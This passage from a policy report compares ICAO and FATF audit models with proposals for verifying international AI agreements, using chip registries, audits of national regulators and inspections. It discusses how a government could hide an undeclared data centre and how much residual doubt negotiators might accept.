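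The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member countries, has run such audits since January 1999. It does not audit airlines or airports, only the laws, resources and capacities with which governments supervise them. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* describes the procedure:

1. ICAO chooses countries each year according to their past results, their level of aviation activity and their progress on known problems.
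2. Its experts work through a standard list of questions, which had 790 entries in the edition used from 2022 to 2024. The questions cover eight elements of oversight, including legislation, qualified staff, licensing, surveillance of licence holders and the resolution of safety problems.
3. The experts mark each question satisfactory or not satisfactory. A country that provides too little evidence fails the question.
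4. The country carries out a plan to correct its failures, and ICAO checks the evidence on a further visit or from headquarters.

The country's score is the share of applicable questions that it passes:

score = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

A country that passed 560 out of 700 applicable questions would score 80%.

ICAO publishes its audit results and puts a red flag on any significant safety concern that a country does not quickly resolve. It cannot ground an airline, so other governments decide how to respond. The United States, for example, can ban a country's airlines if it finds that the country's oversight falls short of ICAO's standards. In 2015 Thailand received a red flag after reportedly meeting only 21 of 100 criteria, according to Payload Asia's *ICAO officially issues an SSC against Thailand*. ICAO removed the flag in 2017, after Thailand had created a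 new regulator and recertified its airlines.

The average score for 159 countries rose from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024, but governments found it easier to set up a regulator than to make it effective. The five elements that cover laws, regulations, organisation, staff and guidance gained 9.6 points on average, while licensing, surveillance and the resolution of safety problems gained only 3.7.

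Old scores are also a poor guide to a country's current score. When ICAO audited countries again, 50 scores rose by an average of 21 points and 39 fell by an average of 15. At the end of 2024 it had not yet audited six member countries, and governments had asked it to postpone ten visits or other activities over the previous three years.

Fatal accidents have become rarer since the audits began, even though air traffic has grown. ICAO credits its audits along with better technology and other safety measures, but its figures don't show how much each contributed.

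### How the Financial Action Task Force evaluates a country

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sends experts from other countries to assess a government's efforts to stop money laundering and terrorist financing. The experts first compare the country's laws with FATF's 40 recommendations and rate it compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant on each. They then visit the country to interview officials and banks, and rate its effectiveness as high, substantial, moderate or low on each of 11 outcomes, such as investigating and prosecuting money launderers. FATF's members discuss the experts' report before it is final. The process takes up to 18 months.

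A country with very poor results usually gets about a year to improve. If it does not, FATF can put it on the grey list, which commits the government to an action plan with deadlines. For countries on the black list, FATF asks its members to apply extra checks to transactions and, in the worst cases, countermeasures.

The lists put pressure on governments. In a 2021 study for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by 7.6% of its GDP on average. Governments have responded by passing laws. FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% ten years earlier, but that many still struggled to make them work. It is much harder to establish whether the evaluations have reduced money laundering, because nobody knows how much goes undetected.

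FATF rates a country's laws and their results separately, and doing the same would be useful for AI. An auditor could ask whether the law let Country A's regulator look for unlicensed data centres, and how many the regulator had found.

### Certifying countries instead of AI firms

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, apply this model to AI. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, while each country's regulator supervised the firms. To earn a certificate, a country would need laws that met the international standards and a regulator able to enforce them. In one version of the standards, the country would have to require licences for:

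- developing and releasing models trained with more than, for example, 10²⁴ operations;
- firms that use more than a set amount of computing for training;
- data centres with more than, for example, 1,000 advanced chips.

Data centres would have to account for the chips they bought, turn away unlicensed customers and report any frontier training.

Certified countries would enforce the arrangement through trade. They would refuse goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and would not sell those countries advanced chips. Trager and colleagues suggest that a country should have to write these trade rules into its own law to be certified. Enforcement would then be automatic unless a government acted to avoid it. Trager and colleagues concede that the arrangement could collapse if a few large markets left. The chip ban would be easier to apply than the import ban, because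 a customs officer cannot tell which AI model helped to design a car.

The proposal protects developers' secrets by leaving supervision to national regulators. Countries that could not afford a capable regulator could ask the new organisation to monitor their firms. The organisation could also track the location and ownership of AI chips, which would help it judge whether a country was following the standards. This tracking would go beyond an audit of regulators and provide part of a chip balance.

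Trager and colleagues limit the proposal to civilian AI, which excludes anything a government builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. They argue that private firms lead AI development, that agreements on military technology take too long, and that civilian rules could be a testing ground for military ones. ICAO's founding treaty likewise does not apply to military aircraft.

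### A good regulator and a secret government project

Suppose Country A has an excellent AI regulator. It has licensed the twelve declared data centres, employs skilled inspectors and has penalised two firms. But the defence ministry has a thirteenth, undeclared data centre with 150,000 H100e, where it is training a forbidden model.

If international auditors asked a national regulator 400 questions and marked 380 of the answers satisfactory, the regulator would score 95% whether or not its government had built a secret site for an AI project. The regulator may not know about the site, may have no authority over the military, or may know but face prison for telling anyone. Even if it investigated, it would have to report its findings to the government that built the site.

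The auditors could ask whether the regulator may inspect military data centres. If it may not, they would need to report the exclusion separately, because a bad answer to one question out of 400 would lower the score by only a quarter of a percentage point. They might also be unable to find out which rules apply to the military, since outsiders cannot tell whether a rule is unpublished or does not exist. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves out defence and national security because governments often exempt these areas from their AI laws and regulate them through unpublished documents.

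A good audit by a national regulator is weak evidence about the government's own conduct. Suppose that out of 1,000 countries like Country A, 50 have a hidden site run by a firm and another 50 have one run by the government. Good regulators expose 40 of the firms' sites and none of the governments'. That leaves 960 countries with no known violation, of which 60 still have a hidden site. The chance of a hidden site in one of these countries is about 6%, down from 10%, and governments run 50 of the 60 remaining sites. Even if regulators exposed every site run by a firm, the chance would fall only to about 5%.

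Someone outside Country A's government would have to look for the ministry's data centre using chip balances, satellite images or tips, and would then need the right to enter it.

### When an audit is enough

ICAO can rely on audits because governments gain little from unsafe airlines. An airline also has to sell tickets and land at foreign airports, where other countries can check its aircraft. But a government could benefit greatly from a secret AI model and never show it to anyone abroad.

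An audit would be enough for an AI agreement if the likely violators were private firms, the government wanted to stop them, and the government could not break the agreement itself. Country B, with its few thousand chips, could meet the last condition. A chip balance could show that its total was far below the limit of 100,000 H100e, so even a dishonest government could not exceed the limit at home. An assessor would still have to ask cloud companies abroad whether Country B was renting chips from them.

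Many countries are probably in this position, since the United States and China together have about 82% of the world's AI computing capacity. An international body could audit regulators in most countries and keep its inspectors for the few that could build a forbidden model. Audits would also be valuable in countries that rent out chips to foreigners, where a competent regulator may be the only authority able to find out who the customers are.

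In the United States and China, an audit could supplement inspections but not replace them. Inspectors could start from a good regulator's records of known sites and customers. The IAEA similarly uses national records but makes its own measurements.

### Proposals and diplomacy in 2025 and 2026

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would develop in five stages:

1. National AI safety institutes test frontier models.
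2. The institutes share their results and methods.
3. Governments agree on common safeguards at AI summits.
4. The agency checks whether firms and governments follow them, first from published documents and later through remote monitoring.
5. The agency tries out audits and inspections of data centres.

Inspections come last because they are the most contentious. The IAEA was founded in 1957 but had no model agreement for comprehensive inspections until the early 1970s. Unlike the organisation Trager and colleagues propose, Belfield's agency would monitor firms and computing clusters directly, though Belfield sees the two designs as points on a spectrum. A companion agreement would let only compliant countries import large numbers of advanced chips, and would set up a chip registry with random audits.

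The registry is the part of this plan most likely to reveal undeclared activity, because the five stages mainly cover known models and sites. Belfield also thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies and exclude China, in which case it could not inspect one of the two leading AI countries.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a network that would start by collecting data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use, along with any information that firms volunteered. Inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely, and other sites when a member country asked or the data contained an anomaly. This approach is closer to a whole-state assessment, because grid and export data can point to undeclared sites.

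The network's automatic triggers would have to be set carefully to limit false alarms. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave this to later work. Their proposal is a sketch from a two-day research event in April 2026.

Daley considers a narrower agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. A jointly governed secretariat would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and request managed access if the evidence suggested a violation. The aim would be to warn each side about what the other was doing, without limiting development.

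On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States and China did not sign. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits. Outside tests of known models would not reveal an undeclared data centre.

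UN Secretary-General Guterres's call of 23 November goes further by including independent checks of advanced models, but he cannot oblige any government to accept them. Governments would still have to decide who would carry out the checks, what the assessor could inspect and whether it could search for undeclared sites.

### How much doubt is acceptable

Any of these assessors would leave some doubt, and governments would have to decide how much they could accept. This question was central to the 1963 test-ban talks, where negotiators disagreed over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year. Inspectors were to visit places where instruments had recorded a tremor that could have been an earthquake or an underground test.

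Suppose there were 100 such tremors a year, ten of them secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random. Three inspections would give them a 27% chance of visiting at least one test site, and seven would give them a 53% chance. If only one tremor were a secret test, the chances would be 3% and 7%. Scientists could calculate these chances, but they could not say whether 27% or 53% was enough, or whether a single secret test mattered.

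Advances in seismology helped narrow the dispute, and were partly why the United States reduced its demand from the 20 inspections it had asked for a few years earlier. But people also used technical arguments for political ends. Daley describes the dispute over muffling a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but how practical it was depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of the ban made the assumptions most favourable to a cheater, while supporters stressed how hard the method would be and what a cheater would risk. Daley expects opponents of an AI agreement to treat every conceivable way of evading it as proof that nobody could verify it.

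The same could happen with Country A. When the three searches in the earlier example shared a blind spot, they left a 4.3% chance of a hidden data centre. Country B might accept that risk if it believed a hidden project would stay far behind the declared ones. But if it believed even a short lead in AI could be decisive, it might demand more inspections, and Country A could regard those inspections as spying.

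Rivals can agree on what their methods detect before they argue about whether the methods are good enough. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the system for verifying the 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty. Daley thinks AI is changing too fast to spend that long and suggests short rounds of joint tests. Government agencies, chip makers, cloud companies and independent scientists would measure what each method detects, what secrets it exposes and how quickly it gives a warning.
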